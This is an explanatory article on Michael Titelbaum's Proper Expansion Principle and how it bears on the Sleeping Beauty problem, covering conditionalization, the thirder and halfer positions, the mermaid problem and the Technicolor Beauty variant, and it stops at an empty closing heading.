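# Titelbaum's Proper Expansion Principle and the Sleeping Beauty Problem

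## What is the Sleeping Beauty problem, and why does the usual updating rule fail on it?

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of probability in which a woman wakes up during an experiment, does not know what day it is, and has to decide how confident to be that a coin landed heads. Philosophers have argued over the answer since 2000, mostly between one-half and one-third. In *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, Michael Titelbaum (2008) proposed a rule about rational belief, the Proper Expansion Principle, and used it to defend one-third. He wanted a new rule because the standard one, conditionalization, fails for beliefs about what day or time it is.

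### The experiment

Beauty volunteers for a study, and on Sunday the researchers explain it to her. They will put her to sleep that night and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday, chat with her and put her back to sleep. If it lands tails, they will do the same on Monday, then erase her memory of that awakening and wake her on Tuesday for another chat. Beauty is certain of all this. Later, she finds herself awake. How confident should she be that the coin came up heads?

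The two awakenings feel exactly alike, so Beauty cannot tell which one she is having. Titelbaum adds that she studied the room so closely on Sunday that she finds nothing new in it on Monday. The drug need not exist, as long as Beauty believes in it.

Most philosophers learned of the problem from Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of similar cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, gave the problem its name. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had published a version in 1997 without choosing between the two answers they saw. Elga begins with a brief argument for each answer. Beauty knew all along that the coin was fair and that the researchers would wake her, so she learns nothing by waking up, and her credence in heads should stay at one-half. But if the researchers ran the experiment many times, only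 about a third of the awakenings would follow a toss of heads, so on any one awakening her credence in heads should be one-third.

### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Rational credences obey the laws of probability; for instance, the credences in two claims that exclude each other add up to the credence that one or the other is true. A conditional credence is the credence a person has in one claim on the supposition that another is true:

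P(x given y) = P(x and y) / P(y)

The formula has no value when P(y) is 0, because it would then divide by zero.

Conditionalization is the usual rule for changing credences over time. The new credence in a claim should equal the old credence in it conditional on everything learned since. Titelbaum illustrates the rule with a woman named Marilynn, who knows that someone has thrown a fair die and that a loudspeaker will soon announce whether the result was odd or even. Before the announcement her credence in "three" is 1/6 and her credence in "odd" is 1/2. The loudspeaker announces "odd". Since a three is always odd, the claim "three and odd" amounts to "three", and her new credence in "three" is

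P(three given odd) = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3

The starting numbers come from David Lewis's 1980 Principal Principle, which requires credence in an outcome to equal its known objective chance unless one has evidence of how the chance process came out. Lewis called such evidence inadmissible. Everyone in the debate agrees that the principle fixes Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 on Sunday, but they disagree about whether she has inadmissible evidence later.

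### Where the rule breaks down

Under conditionalization, a certainty stays certain whatever evidence comes later. If P(x) is 1, then P(x and y) equals P(y) for any y, so P(x given y) is also 1. This does no harm in Marilynn's case, because if the die came up odd, it will still have come up odd next week.

A context-sensitive claim is one whose truth-value can differ between contexts, such as "Today is Sunday" or "It is now nine o'clock". Conditionalization makes certainty permanent, which is absurd for such claims. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, describes someone watching an accurate clock. At 9:00 she is certain that it is 9:00, and by conditionalization she should still be certain that it is 9:00 when the clock shows 9:01. Lewis wrote in 1979 that decision theory would need very little alteration to handle such beliefs, but he later conceded in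 a footnote that it needs more, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs*.

On Sunday night, Beauty's credence in "Today is Sunday" is 1. When she wakes, she knows that claim is false, yet conditionalization would have her keep that credence. Her new evidence is "Today is Monday or Tuesday", to which she gave credence 0 on Sunday. Credences conditional on a claim with credence 0 are undefined, so the rule cannot give her a credence in heads or in any other claim.

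On Monday morning Beauty has not yet forgotten anything, so amnesia itself does not explain why the updating rule fails. She is no longer certain that today is Sunday, but anyone who stays up past midnight on a Sunday loses that certainty too. They normally become certain that today is Monday instead. Beauty cannot, because the threat of memory loss leaves her unsure which day it is.

Titelbaum responds by restricting conditionalization to periods in which the person loses no certainty, and by adding the Proper Expansion Principle to recover some of what the restriction gives up. Conditionalization still looks safe within a single day. "Today is Monday" does not change its truth-value between Monday morning and Monday evening, so Beauty can learn it much as Marilynn learns that the die came up odd. Elga and Lewis both treat it that way, but they disagree about the credence Beauty should start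 with when she wakes.

### Elga's argument for one-third

When Beauty wakes, she is in one of three situations, which Elga labels as follows:

- H1: the coin lands heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin lands tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin lands tails and it is Tuesday.

Suppose first that the researchers tell her the coin landed tails. She is then in T1 or T2. The two feel the same, and the same facts about the world hold in both; they differ only in where she is within it. Elga applies a narrow principle of indifference and gives them equal credence. By conditionalization, her credences in T1 and T2 must already have been equal before she was told the result, so P(T1) = P(T2).

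Suppose instead that the researchers tell Beauty it is Monday, which leaves H1 and T1. They wake her on Monday whatever the coin does, so they could wait until Monday night to toss it. Elga holds that the timing of the toss should make no difference to her credence. If they wait, she is thinking about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. Working backwards as before, P(H1) = P(T1).

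All three credences are therefore equal. They add up to 1, so each is 1/3. The coin lands heads only in H1, so the credence in heads is also 1/3.

Elga admits that this is a strange change of mind. On Sunday Beauty can foresee that she will drop from 1/2 to 1/3, though she expects no mishap before then and no new information, by which he means evidence that rules out some way the world might be. His explanation is that her position in time has become relevant to the coin. On waking she has credence 2/3 that it is Monday, in which case heads has probability 1/2, and credence 1/3 that it is Tuesday, in which case heads is impossible:

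(2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3

On Sunday no such uncertainty was pulling the figure down.

The contested step is the claim that her credence should be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. Justifying this with the Principal Principle requires assuming that "Today is Monday" is admissible evidence. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, objects that intuitions about admissibility are no firmer in this case than intuitions about the answer, so we cannot use the principle to settle the matter. That seems right about the principle taken alone, so an argument for one-third that avoids this step would be valuable.

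### Lewis's argument for one-half

Lewis replied to Elga in 2001 with three premises:

1. On Sunday night Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2.
2. Between then and her awakening she gains no new evidence about the coin except self-locating evidence, namely that today is Monday or Tuesday. (A self-locating claim is a claim about who, where or when one is.)
3. Only new relevant evidence changes a credence, and "Today is Monday or Tuesday" is not relevant to heads versus tails.

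It follows that on waking her credence in heads is still 1/2. Lewis accepts Elga's indifference between the two tails situations, so T1 and T2 get 1/4 each. He also accepts that Beauty should conditionalize when she learns that it is Monday, and the result is awkward:

P(heads given Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

So Beauty ends up two-thirds confident that a fair coin will land heads, even if it has not been tossed yet. Lewis accepted this too. He argued that learning that it is Monday gives her evidence about the future, namely that she is not now in it, and that this evidence is inadmissible.

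Bostrom makes the awkwardness more obvious by changing the numbers. In his version, tails leads to a million further awakenings after Monday instead of one. By Lewis's reasoning, a Beauty who learns that it is Monday should have credence 1,000,001/1,000,002 in heads. Elga's reasoning also has an extreme consequence, that she should have credence only 1/1,000,002 in heads on waking. Bostrom rejects both views on these grounds.

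Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, challenges Lewis's third premise by supposing that Beauty has a lucid dream before waking time on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she knows that it is Monday or Tuesday. By Lewis's own reasoning that is irrelevant, so her credence in heads is still 1/2, but part of that credence is now in "heads and Tuesday". When the researchers wake her, she can rule that possibility out, and conditionalizing lowers her credence in heads below 1/2. If she gave each of the four combinations of coin and day 1/4 in the dream, it falls to exactly 1/3. A follower of Lewis can answer that the original Beauty does not dream, or that credences in dreams do not count. But then her rational credence about a coin toss depends on whether she dreamt beforehand, which is hard to believe.

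### The double halfers

Some philosophers, called double-halfers, agree with Lewis that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes. But they think it should stay at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, rather than rise to 2/3. Bostrom and Meacham defend this view, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern has proposed an updating rule with the same results.

In Meacham's version, Beauty first divides her credence among possible worlds (complete ways things might be), then divides each world's share among the places and times she might occupy in it. On waking, she gives heads and tails 1/2 each, and splits the tails share into 1/4 for Monday and 1/4 for Tuesday. When she learns that it is Monday, her 1/4 credence in Tuesday moves to tails-and-Monday, because she has not ruled out any possible world. Ordinary conditionalization would instead scale up the remaining heads and tails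 possibilities in proportion, which is how Lewis gets 2/3 for heads.

This view appears to violate conditionalization. Just before Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads conditional on its being Monday is 2/3, but once she learns it, her credence in heads is 1/2. Bostrom denies that this is a violation. He holds that the 2/3 applies to a Beauty who does not know that it is Monday and the 1/2 to a Beauty who does, and that ordinary notation hides the difference.

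| Credence in heads | On Sunday | On waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder (Elga) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer (Lewis) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer (Bostrom, Meacham) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Thirders hold the majority of published positions, by Ackermans's account, though both kinds of halfer still have defenders.

### The Relevance-Limiting Thesis

Much of the sympathy for the answer one-half comes from a general idea about self-locating information. Such information usually brings other information with it. An airline passenger who learns that it is now 6 p.m. also learns that her flight lands after 6 p.m., and may reasonably become more confident that the crew will serve dinner. But suppose someone is at home in the dark with the phone unplugged, watching a film she knows by heart. As it plays, she learns only that time has passed, and it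 seems that her opinions about the rest of the world should not change. Titelbaum calls the generalization of this intuition the Relevance-Limiting Thesis: it is never rational for someone who learns only self-locating information to respond by changing a credence in a non-self-locating claim.

"The coin lands heads" is a non-self-locating claim, and Beauty learns only self-locating claims between Sunday night and Monday morning. If the thesis is true, she must wake with credence 1/2 in heads, not 1/3. Lewis gave no support for the third premise. Titelbaum reports that Lewis's defenders most often give this kind of reason for it in conversation.

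They cannot consistently give it, because Lewis has Beauty's credence in heads rise from 1/2 to 2/3 when she learns, after waking on Monday, that it is Monday, which is again purely self-locating information. Titelbaum, who credits Darren Bradley with the observation, concludes that Lewis's position violates the thesis. Bostrom had made much the same complaint, that Lewis counts "it is Monday" as relevant to the coin and "it is Monday or Tuesday" as irrelevant without arguing for the difference. Of the three positions in the table, only the double halfer's is compatible with the thesis.

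## What does the Proper Expansion Principle say, and why accept it?

The Proper Expansion Principle connects two models of the same story. A story, in Titelbaum's sense, describes someone who starts out certain of some things and becomes certain of others over time. A model of the story shows what those changing certainties require of her other credences.

### Models and verdicts

To build a model, one picks a finite set of times and then a modelling language. The language consists of some basic sentences, each standing for a claim, and every sentence one can form from them with "and", "or", "not" and the like. Credences attach to these sentences, not to the propositions they express. On a Friday, "The shop is open today" arguably expresses the same proposition as "The shop is open on Friday", but someone who has lost track of the days can reasonably believe one more strongly than the other.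 On Saturday, "The shop is open today" is still the same sentence, though the person may have a different credence in it.

A model also has constraints. Some are the same in every model: the laws of probability, the formula for conditional credence, and the rules for change over time. Others come from the story. For each sentence and each time, the modeller must state whether the person is certain of that sentence at that time. The modeller may also specify numerical credences, for instance that the person's credence in heads is 1/2 because she knows the coin is fair.

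A history assigns credences to all the sentences at all the times. The model is the set of histories that satisfy the constraints, and a verdict is an equation or inequality that holds in all of them. Suppose a model has the verdict that, at noon, the person's credence in rain is below 0.5. If her credence is 0.7, she falls short of ideal rationality by the model's standard. If it is 0.3, she meets this requirement but may still violate others. Wilson (2014), in a review of Titelbaum's book *Quitting Certainties*, stresses that verdicts are necessary but not sufficient conditions for ideal rationality.

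### Limited Conditionalization

Titelbaum's restricted version of conditionalization, from 2008, is called Limited Conditionalization (LC). Take an earlier time 1 and a later time 2. If every sentence of the modelling language that was certain at time 1 is still certain at time 2, then for any sentence x

P2(x) = P1(x given all the certainties gained since time 1)

If the person has lost even one certainty, LC does not apply.

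This is a serious drawback, because whenever a model includes a sentence such as "It is now nine o'clock", LC is likely to imply nothing about how the agent's earlier and later credences are related, though surely they are related somehow. The Proper Expansion Principle recovers the missing connections by using a second model, with a smaller language, to which LC does apply.

### Proper expansions

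Let M be a model with language L, and let M+ be a model of the same story with language L+. M+ is an expansion of M if it meets three conditions:

- L+ contains every sentence of L.
- The two models cover the same times.
- Any constraint from the story that concerns only sentences of L holds in one model exactly when it holds in the other.

An expansion may add anything at all to the language. A *proper* expansion may add only sentences that already have a stand-in. Writing x ≡ y for "x and y have the same truth-value", M+ is a proper expansion of M if it is an expansion and

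for every sentence y of L+, and for every time t, there is a sentence x of L such that P+(x ≡ y) = 1 at t

M is then a proper reduction of M+. The stand-in x need not mean the same as y, as long as the person is certain at that time that x and y are either both true or both false. The stand-in may also change from one time to the next, because "there is a sentence x" comes after "for every time t".

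Two facts make the test easier to pass. First, only the sentences the person is unsure about need checking. Every language contains a tautology, such as "p or not p", and a contradiction, such as "p and not p". If she is certain that y is true, the tautology can stand in for it, and if she is certain that y is false, the contradiction can. Second, only the basic sentences need checking, since the stand-ins for compound sentences follow from theirs.

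The 2008 principle then reads: if M+ is a proper expansion of M, every verdict of M is also a verdict of M+.

### A worked example: Sleeping In

Titelbaum illustrates the method with a story called Sleeping In. Olga wakes to find her clock blinking "6 a.m.". The blinking shows that the clock reset during the night, but she is certain that it is no more than a few hours off. She goes back to sleep, and when she wakes again, the clock is blinking "2 p.m.". How confident should she be that it is now afternoon?

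Two basic sentences of the model contain "now":

- *Two*: the clock now reads 2 p.m.
- *pm*: it is now afternoon.

The other four do not:

- *1stTwo*: the first time Olga wakes, the clock reads 2 p.m.
- *1stpm*: the first time Olga wakes, it is afternoon.
- *2ndTwo*: the second time Olga wakes, the clock reads 2 p.m.
- *2ndpm*: the second time Olga wakes, it is afternoon.

At her first awakening Olga is certain that *Two* is false, and at her second she is certain that it is true. She has therefore lost her certainty in "not *Two*", so LC does not apply. Ordinary conditionalization would be worse, since it would require her to conditionalize on a claim to which she had given credence 0.

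Now remove the two "now" sentences. The other four do not change their truth-values as the morning passes, and Olga forgets nothing, so in this smaller language she loses no certainty between her awakenings. The only thing she learns is *2ndTwo*. LC therefore gives

P2(*2ndpm*) = P1(*2ndpm* given *2ndTwo*)

This result carries over to the original model if the smaller model is a proper reduction of it. At the first awakening, Olga is certain that *Two* has the same truth-value as *1stTwo*, and *pm* the same as *1stpm*. At the second, she is certain that *Two* has the same truth-value as *2ndTwo*, and *pm* the same as *2ndpm*. So at each time, she is certain that each missing sentence has the same truth-value as some sentence in the smaller model. The principle therefore applies, and the equation holds in the original model too.

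One step remains. At the second awakening Olga is certain that *pm* and *2ndpm* have the same truth-value, so her credences in them must be equal, and

P2(*pm*) = P1(*2ndpm* given *2ndTwo*)

Olga can work out the right-hand side as she drifts back to sleep. Suppose she then has credence 0.10 that the clock will read 2 p.m. when she next wakes, and credence 0.08 that it will read 2 p.m. and the time will be afternoon. When she wakes and sees "2 p.m.", her credence that it is now afternoon should be 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. This seems clearly right, and LC alone could not have produced it.

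The method works because Olga always has a description of the present moment that refers to the same time whenever she uses it, first "the first time Olga wakes" and later "the second time Olga wakes". Beauty has no such description when she wakes.

The example also shows why LC excludes every loss of certainty, not just jumps in credence from 1 to 0. Suppose LC excluded only those jumps, and we removed *Two* from Olga's language but kept *pm*. Her credence in *pm* goes from 0 to some middling value, so no credence jumps from 1 to 0, and the weaker rule would apply. But conditionalization can never raise a credence from 0, so it would require Olga to be certain that it is not afternoon when her clock reads 2 p.m. The Proper Expansion Principle would then carry that absurd verdict back to the full model.

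### Reasons to accept the principle

Titelbaum's main argument is that his whole framework gives the right answers in stories where everyone agrees about the answer. Sleeping In is one such story, and the case of Marilynn and the die is another. One might worry that Marilynn learns not only "odd" but also that time has passed. Adding "The announcement has been made" to her language creates a proper expansion, since she is certain that the sentence is false before the announcement and true afterwards. The verdicts about the die stay the same, as they should.

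He also offers an explanation of why the principle should hold. In his example, someone is wondering whether greenhouse gases raise the Earth's temperature, and her language has sentences about whether July 4th and July 5th, 2006 are unseasonably hot. She always knows the date. We then add "Today is July 4th", "Today is July 5th" and "Today is unseasonably hot" to her language. On the 4th, "Today is unseasonably hot" amounts to the claim that July 4th is unseasonably hot, and on the 5th it amounts to the same claim about July 5th. In the model, "today" is just a synonym that gives her new ways to express the same information, so adding it should not change her opinion about greenhouse gases.

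He compares this with a story in which someone knows throughout that Bruce Wayne is Batman. She learns that Batman has found the Joker's hideout, and she has some credence that the Joker will be caught. Adding sentences about Bruce Wayne to her language doesn't change that credence. Here the result follows from the other constraints, so it doesn't depend on intuition.

An opponent could say that almost anything can be evidence for almost anything else, so there may be some story in which facts about what day it is are evidence about greenhouse gases. Titelbaum answers that the same objection would apply to the Batman case, where we can prove it wrong. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the proof depends on "Bruce Wayne" standing for the same person throughout, whereas "today" stands for a different day each time. Titelbaum does not want to rely much on the comparison.

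### What can be proved, and what cannot

Some instances of the principle are theorems. If a verdict concerns only one time, it carries over to any expansion, proper or not, because the laws of probability hold in both models. The interesting verdicts connect different times.

For these, Titelbaum defines a *perfect* expansion by swapping two quantifiers in the definition of a proper one:

| Type of expansion | Condition |
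|---|---|
| Proper | for every y, for every time t, there is an x such that P+(x ≡ y) = 1 at t |
| Perfect | for every y, there is an x such that, for every time t, P+(x ≡ y) = 1 at t |

In a perfect expansion, each new sentence matches the same original sentence throughout the story. For example, "Bruce Wayne finds the hideout" always matches "Batman finds the hideout". But "Today is unseasonably hot" matches one sentence on the 4th and a different one on the 5th, so the expansion that adds it is proper but not perfect.

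Every verdict of a model carries over to its perfect expansions, and this can be proved from the other constraints alone. Suppose LC applies in the smaller model, so that no certainty is lost there. If some sentence y in the larger model went from certain to uncertain, its permanent stand-in x would too. But x belongs to the smaller language, where no certainty is lost, so LC must also apply in the larger model. Similarly, anything new the person learns in the larger language has a stand-in among the things she learns in the smaller one, so conditionalizing gives the same result in both.

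A second step extends the proof to any proper expansion in which the person never loses a certainty. At the first time in the story, each y has some stand-in x, and she is certain that x ≡ y. She remains certain of this, so x can stand in for y at every later time too. The expansion is therefore perfect.

But we need the principle for cases in which she does lose certainties. In Sleeping In, the stand-in for "It is now afternoon" changes from *1stpm* to *2ndpm*, and Olga stops being certain that "now" refers to her first awakening. The proof covers neither this case nor Beauty's move from Sunday to Monday. For these cases the principle is an extrapolation from the provable ones, and we have to justify it by showing that it gives the right answers.

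### Which model to trust

Even with perfect rules, a model can give wrong results if its language omits something relevant. If "odd" is removed from Marilynn's language, leaving only "three", the announcement changes none of the certainties that the language can express. By LC, her credence in "three" should then stay the same, but the fuller model shows that it should rise.

Titelbaum therefore adds the rule that a model's verdicts should not be trusted if an expansion of the model does not reproduce them. The expansion may contradict a verdict, as in Marilynn's case, or it may have no verdict, perhaps because a new sentence loses certainty and makes LC inapplicable. One should trust the model whose language includes all the languages tried so far. This makes every conclusion provisional, because no language can express every claim and a critic can always suggest another that might matter.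 The Proper Expansion Principle limits the effect of such suggestions, because adding a claim that has a stand-in at every time leaves the existing verdicts in place.

### The mermaid problem

Sarah Moss's *Updating as Communication* (2012) describes a simple case, now known as the mermaid problem, in which the 2008 principle gives the wrong answer. Someone has credence 1/4 that it is Thursday, 1/4 that it is Friday and 1/2 that it is Saturday. A day later, she learns that it is not Sunday. What should her credences be now?

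If yesterday was Thursday, today is Friday, and if yesterday was Friday, today is Saturday. Yesterday can't have been Saturday, because she has just ruled out that today is Sunday. The two remaining possibilities started with equal credence, so she should now have credence 1/2 that today is Friday and 1/2 that it is Saturday.

We can get this answer by the same method as in Sleeping In. Call the day on which the story starts Day One, and use a language that has sentences such as "Day One is a Thursday" and no sentences containing "today". She loses no certainties in this language, and she learns that Day One is not a Saturday. By LC, her new credence that Day One is a Thursday is

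(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2

On the second day this is also her credence that today is Friday.

But there is another route. Keep the "today" sentences and throw out the ones about Day One. At the start she is certain that today is Thursday, Friday or Saturday. A day later she is certain that it is Friday or Saturday. She has lost no certainties in this language either, and the only one she has gained is that today is not Thursday. So LC applies, and it gives

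P(today is Friday) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3

P(today is Saturday) = (1/2) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 2/3

This is plainly a mistake. It treats her earlier credence that "today" was Friday as if it had been about the day that is "today" now. Yet both small models are proper reductions of the model that contains all the sentences, as their stand-ins show:

| Claim about Day One | Stand-in on Day One | Stand-in a day later |
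|---|---|---|
| Day One is a Thursday | Today is Thursday | Today is Friday |
| Day One is a Friday | Today is Friday | Today is Saturday |
| Day One is a Saturday | Today is Saturday | Today is Sunday (now ruled out) |

Having the same truth-value is symmetrical, so if a claim about Day One can stand in for a claim about today, the reverse is also true. The 2008 principle therefore carries both sets of verdicts into the full model, where they contradict each other, so no history can satisfy them all.

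The case also exposes a gap in LC. Lost certainties are a good sign that a claim's truth-value may have changed, but it can change even when the agent loses no certainty. If the woman had not learned that it is not Sunday, she would have lost her earlier certainty in "Today is not Sunday", and LC would not have applied to the "today" language. Her new evidence happens to restore that certainty, so no lost certainty indicates that the day has changed. The argument from synonyms does not help either, because if "today" is merely a new way to talk about Day One, the reverse is equally true.

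### The 2013 revision

In his 2013 book *Quitting Certainties*, Titelbaum responds by restricting the principle. According to Kim's *Titelbaum's Theory of De Se Updating and Two Versions of Sleeping Beauty* (2015), the new version says that a model's verdicts carry over from a proper reduction only if that reduction is context-insensitive. D'Alfonso (2014), in a review of the book, describes such a reduction as one whose language contains only claims whose truth-values do not vary between contexts.

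The restriction breaks the symmetry because the Day One language satisfies it and the "today" language does not, so only the correct answer carries over to the full model. The larger model contradicts the faulty verdicts in the "today" model, so we reject them under the rule about which model to trust. The result for Sleeping In is unchanged, because the smaller model there was already context-insensitive.

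The repair gives up an advantage that Titelbaum claimed for his formal rules in 2008. They were purely syntactical, so a modeller could apply them by checking which sentences had credence 1, without asking what the sentences meant. Now the modeller must also know which sentences stand for context-sensitive claims. That seems reasonable, since conditionalization only makes sense for a claim that keeps its truth-value. But the main reason to accept the principle was supposed to be that the framework gets uncontroversial cases right, and it got this one wrong. Kim argues that another case defeats even the revised version.

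The book also replaces LC with a rule called Generalized Conditionalization, which covers memory loss. In the form given by Smith (2013), in a review of *Quitting Certainties*, it is

P2(x given the certainties lost since time 1) = P1(x given the certainties gained since time 1)

provided that neither side conditionalizes on something with credence 0. Suppose that at noon someone knows only that a fair die landed odd. By evening she has forgotten this, but she has learned that it landed on three or lower. At noon, supposing that the result is three or lower, she has credence 1/2 in "three", because only one and three remain. In the evening, supposing that the result is odd, she should again have credence 1/2. Wilson explains the idea behind this as a kind of consistency: being certain of one claim and supposing another should lead to the same credences as being certain of the second and supposing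 the first.

Smith objects that memories usually fade gradually. Someone who saw a die land on six and slowly forgets it may pass through many credences between 1 and 1/6, whereas the new rule says her credence should drop sharply as soon as she stops being certain. Smith thinks this limits where the framework applies but doesn't refute it. The new rule still can't handle "today" and "now" by itself, so the Proper Expansion Principle remains necessary. Where someone only gains certainties, as Olga does in the smaller language, Generalized Conditionalization and LC give the same results.

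## How does the principle lead to the answer one-third?

Unlike Olga, Beauty has no description that can replace "today" on Monday morning, so the Proper Expansion Principle cannot directly connect her credences on Sunday night with those on Monday morning. Titelbaum avoids this problem in two ways. He compares her credences at both times with those on Monday night, when she knows what day it is, and he changes the story so that she can tell the two awakenings apart.

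### By way of Monday night

Like Elga, Titelbaum supposes that whenever the researchers wake Beauty, they tell her what day it is before she goes back to sleep. She knows on Sunday that they will do this, and he assumes that this does not affect the credence she should have on waking. P0 stands for her credences on Sunday night, P1 for those on Monday morning before she learns the day, and P2 for those on Monday night after she learns it.

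Take the two Monday times first, in a language with the basic sentences "heads" and "Today is Monday". Beauty loses no certainty during the day, and what she gains is "Today is Monday". LC therefore gives

P2(heads) = P1(heads given Monday) = P1(heads) / P1(Monday)

The last step holds because, if the coin lands heads, she is awake only on Monday, so "heads and Monday" is equivalent to "heads". When she wakes, she is not certain that it is Monday, so P1(Monday) is below 1, and dividing by it gives a larger number. So her credence in heads must be lower on Monday morning than on Monday night. Elga and Lewis both accept this.

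Now compare Sunday night with Monday night. "Today is Monday" goes from certainly false to certainly true, so LC does not apply. But it does apply if we remove that sentence and keep only "heads". In this smaller language Beauty neither gains nor loses a certainty, so

P2(heads) = P0(heads)

The missing sentence has a stand-in at both times, a contradiction on Sunday and a tautology on Monday night. The Proper Expansion Principle therefore carries the equation back to the full language. The 2013 version allows this too, because "heads" is not context-sensitive. Putting the two results together,

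P1(heads) < P2(heads) = P0(heads)

So Beauty's credence in heads should fall when she wakes. This is enough to refute both Lewis's position and the Relevance-Limiting Thesis. The argument uses no principle of indifference and no facts about chance. It also avoids the contested question in Elga's argument of whether "Today is Monday" is admissible evidence.

However, it does not show how far her credence should fall. If P0(heads) is 1/2 and q is her credence on waking that it is Monday given tails, the two equations imply that

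P1(heads) = q / (1 + q)

This is 1/3 when q = 1/2, but about 0.47 when q = 0.9 and about 0.09 when q = 0.1. As Wilson points out in the review of *Quitting Certainties*, reaching 1/3 this way requires Elga's indifference between the two tails awakenings.

Wilson also worries about combining the results of two models. Titelbaum can't use a single model covering all three times, because "Today is Monday" has no stand-in on Monday morning, so the language with only "heads" would no longer be a proper reduction. He therefore has to assume that what rationality requires between Sunday night and Monday night does not depend on whether we also model the morning in between. That assumption is plausible, but Kim, whose objection is discussed below, combines models in the same way and gets the opposite answer.

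### Objections to the Monday step

Joel Pust denies that anyone can conditionalize on a newly acquired self-locating belief. On his view, "Today is Monday" expresses a different proposition at noon than it does five minutes later, so Beauty could not have had an earlier credence in what she later learns. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, replies that "today" can refer to the whole day. The proposition then stays the same all day, and Beauty can safely conditionalize as long as she knows that the day has not changed. This reply seems right, and it fits Titelbaum's practice of attaching credences to sentences.

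Bostrom objects that the model leaves out part of what Beauty has learned. By Monday night, she has learned that it is Monday and that someone has told her so today. Her new credence in heads should therefore equal her morning credence in heads conditional on both claims, and he sees no reason why this conditional credence should be higher than her morning credence in heads.

Titelbaum replied in 2008 by adding the sentence "I have been told today that today is Monday". In the morning Beauty is certain that it is false, and at night she is certain that it is true. A contradiction can therefore replace it in the morning, and a tautology can replace it at night. This makes the larger model a proper expansion, so every verdict carries over. As in the case of Marilynn and the loudspeaker, the extra sentence adds only that some time has passed.

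The 2013 restriction is a problem for this reply. The smaller model contains the context-sensitive sentence "Today is Monday", so on a strict reading its verdicts no longer carry over. The theorem about stories without lost certainties does not help either, because Beauty loses her certainty that she has not been told.

One remedy is to apply the restriction only to changes within the story. "Today is Monday" keeps its truth-value from Monday morning to Monday night, and Beauty knows this. This narrower restriction still solves the mermaid problem, where "Today is Friday" can change its truth-value overnight.

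Another remedy is to split Bostrom's extra claim into two parts. The first is "At some point today, the researchers tell me that it is Monday". Beauty is certain all day that this has the same truth-value as "Today is Monday", so adding it creates a perfect expansion, and the verdicts provably carry over. The second is that the time for the announcement has passed. To keep his objection, Bostrom would have to hold that the passing of a few hours is evidence about the coin. His objection therefore fails, but the answer now relies partly on a judgment about relevance, which the purely formal rules of 2008 did not require.

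Another worry is about memory. In 2003, Frank Arntzenius described cases in which conditionalization goes wrong because someone forgets something, or merely suspects that they have. Beauty might be such a case, since on Monday morning she cannot rule out that the researchers have erased a day from her memory. Titelbaum answers that these cases cause trouble by making people lose certainties, and that Beauty loses certainties between Sunday and Monday only because the claims in question are context-sensitive.

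He also describes a version with no amnesia. If the coin lands tails, the researchers wake Beauty only once, but they also make a perfect copy of her and wake it at the same time in an identical room. She then doesn't know whether she is Beauty or the copy, so "I" causes the same difficulty that "today" did.

### Technicolor Beauty

For the second route, Titelbaum gives Beauty a friend on the research team. While the others toss the coin, the friend rolls a fair die in another room. If the result is odd, the friend puts a red paper where Beauty will see it on Monday, and a blue one there on Tuesday. If it is even, the order is reversed. Beauty knows all this on Sunday. She later wakes up and sees a red paper. (It is Monday, though she doesn't know that.)

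Beauty can now replace "today" with "the red-paper day". On Sunday, the replacement for "Today is Monday" is a contradiction, and on Monday morning it is "Monday is the red-paper day". We can therefore remove "Today is Monday" and use a language that contains only tenseless sentences, as the 2013 version requires. In this language, Beauty loses no certainties. She learns, in effect, that she wakes on the red-paper day.

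On Sunday she was not certain of that. If the coin lands heads, she wakes only on Monday, and there is a probability of 1/2 that the paper is red that day. If it lands tails, she wakes on both days and is sure to see red on one of them. By LC, her new credence in heads is

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

By the Proper Expansion Principle, this result also holds in the language that includes "Today is Monday". The calculation uses the Principal Principle for the coin and the die, but only on Sunday, when everyone agrees that it applies. Even without these chances, Beauty's credence in heads would have to fall, as long as she was unsure on Sunday how the coin would land and which paper she would see if it landed heads.

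On Sunday there are four equally likely combinations of coin and die. The table shows her credences in them after she sees red, first for a thirder and then for a Lewisian halfer who keeps credence 1/2 in heads:

| Coin and die | If today is the red-paper day, it is | Sunday | Thirder | Lewisian halfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, odd | Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Heads, even | (she never sees red) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
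| Tails, odd | Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails, even | Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

On the thirder's view, the two tails rows are equal, so Beauty should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely given tails. Elga had to assume this even split, but here it follows from the fairness of the die.

The table also shows her credence that the die landed odd, which rises from 1/2 on Sunday to 2/3 for the thirder and 3/4 for the halfer. Wilson writes that Titelbaum shows "some halfers" to be committed to such shifts, even though the second chance event is physically independent of the first. Wilson does not say which halfers, but the description fits Lewisian halfers who stay at 1/2 on seeing red. Double halfers of Meacham's kind rule out the world in which the coin lands heads and the die lands even, and end up with the thirder's figures.

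The thirder's credence shifts too, so a shift alone is not a mistake, but the halfer's shift is hard to justify. Seeing red rules out only the combination of heads and even, which counts equally against heads and against even. Yet the Lewisian halfer changes her opinion about the die and not about the coin.

According to *Wilhelm and Lando on centred credence and chance*, a separate argument that Titelbaum gave in 2012 concerns a fair coin that the researchers will toss "today". The thirder can give heads credence 1/2, matching the chance, but most halfers cannot.

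### Where the Lewisian halfer must disagree

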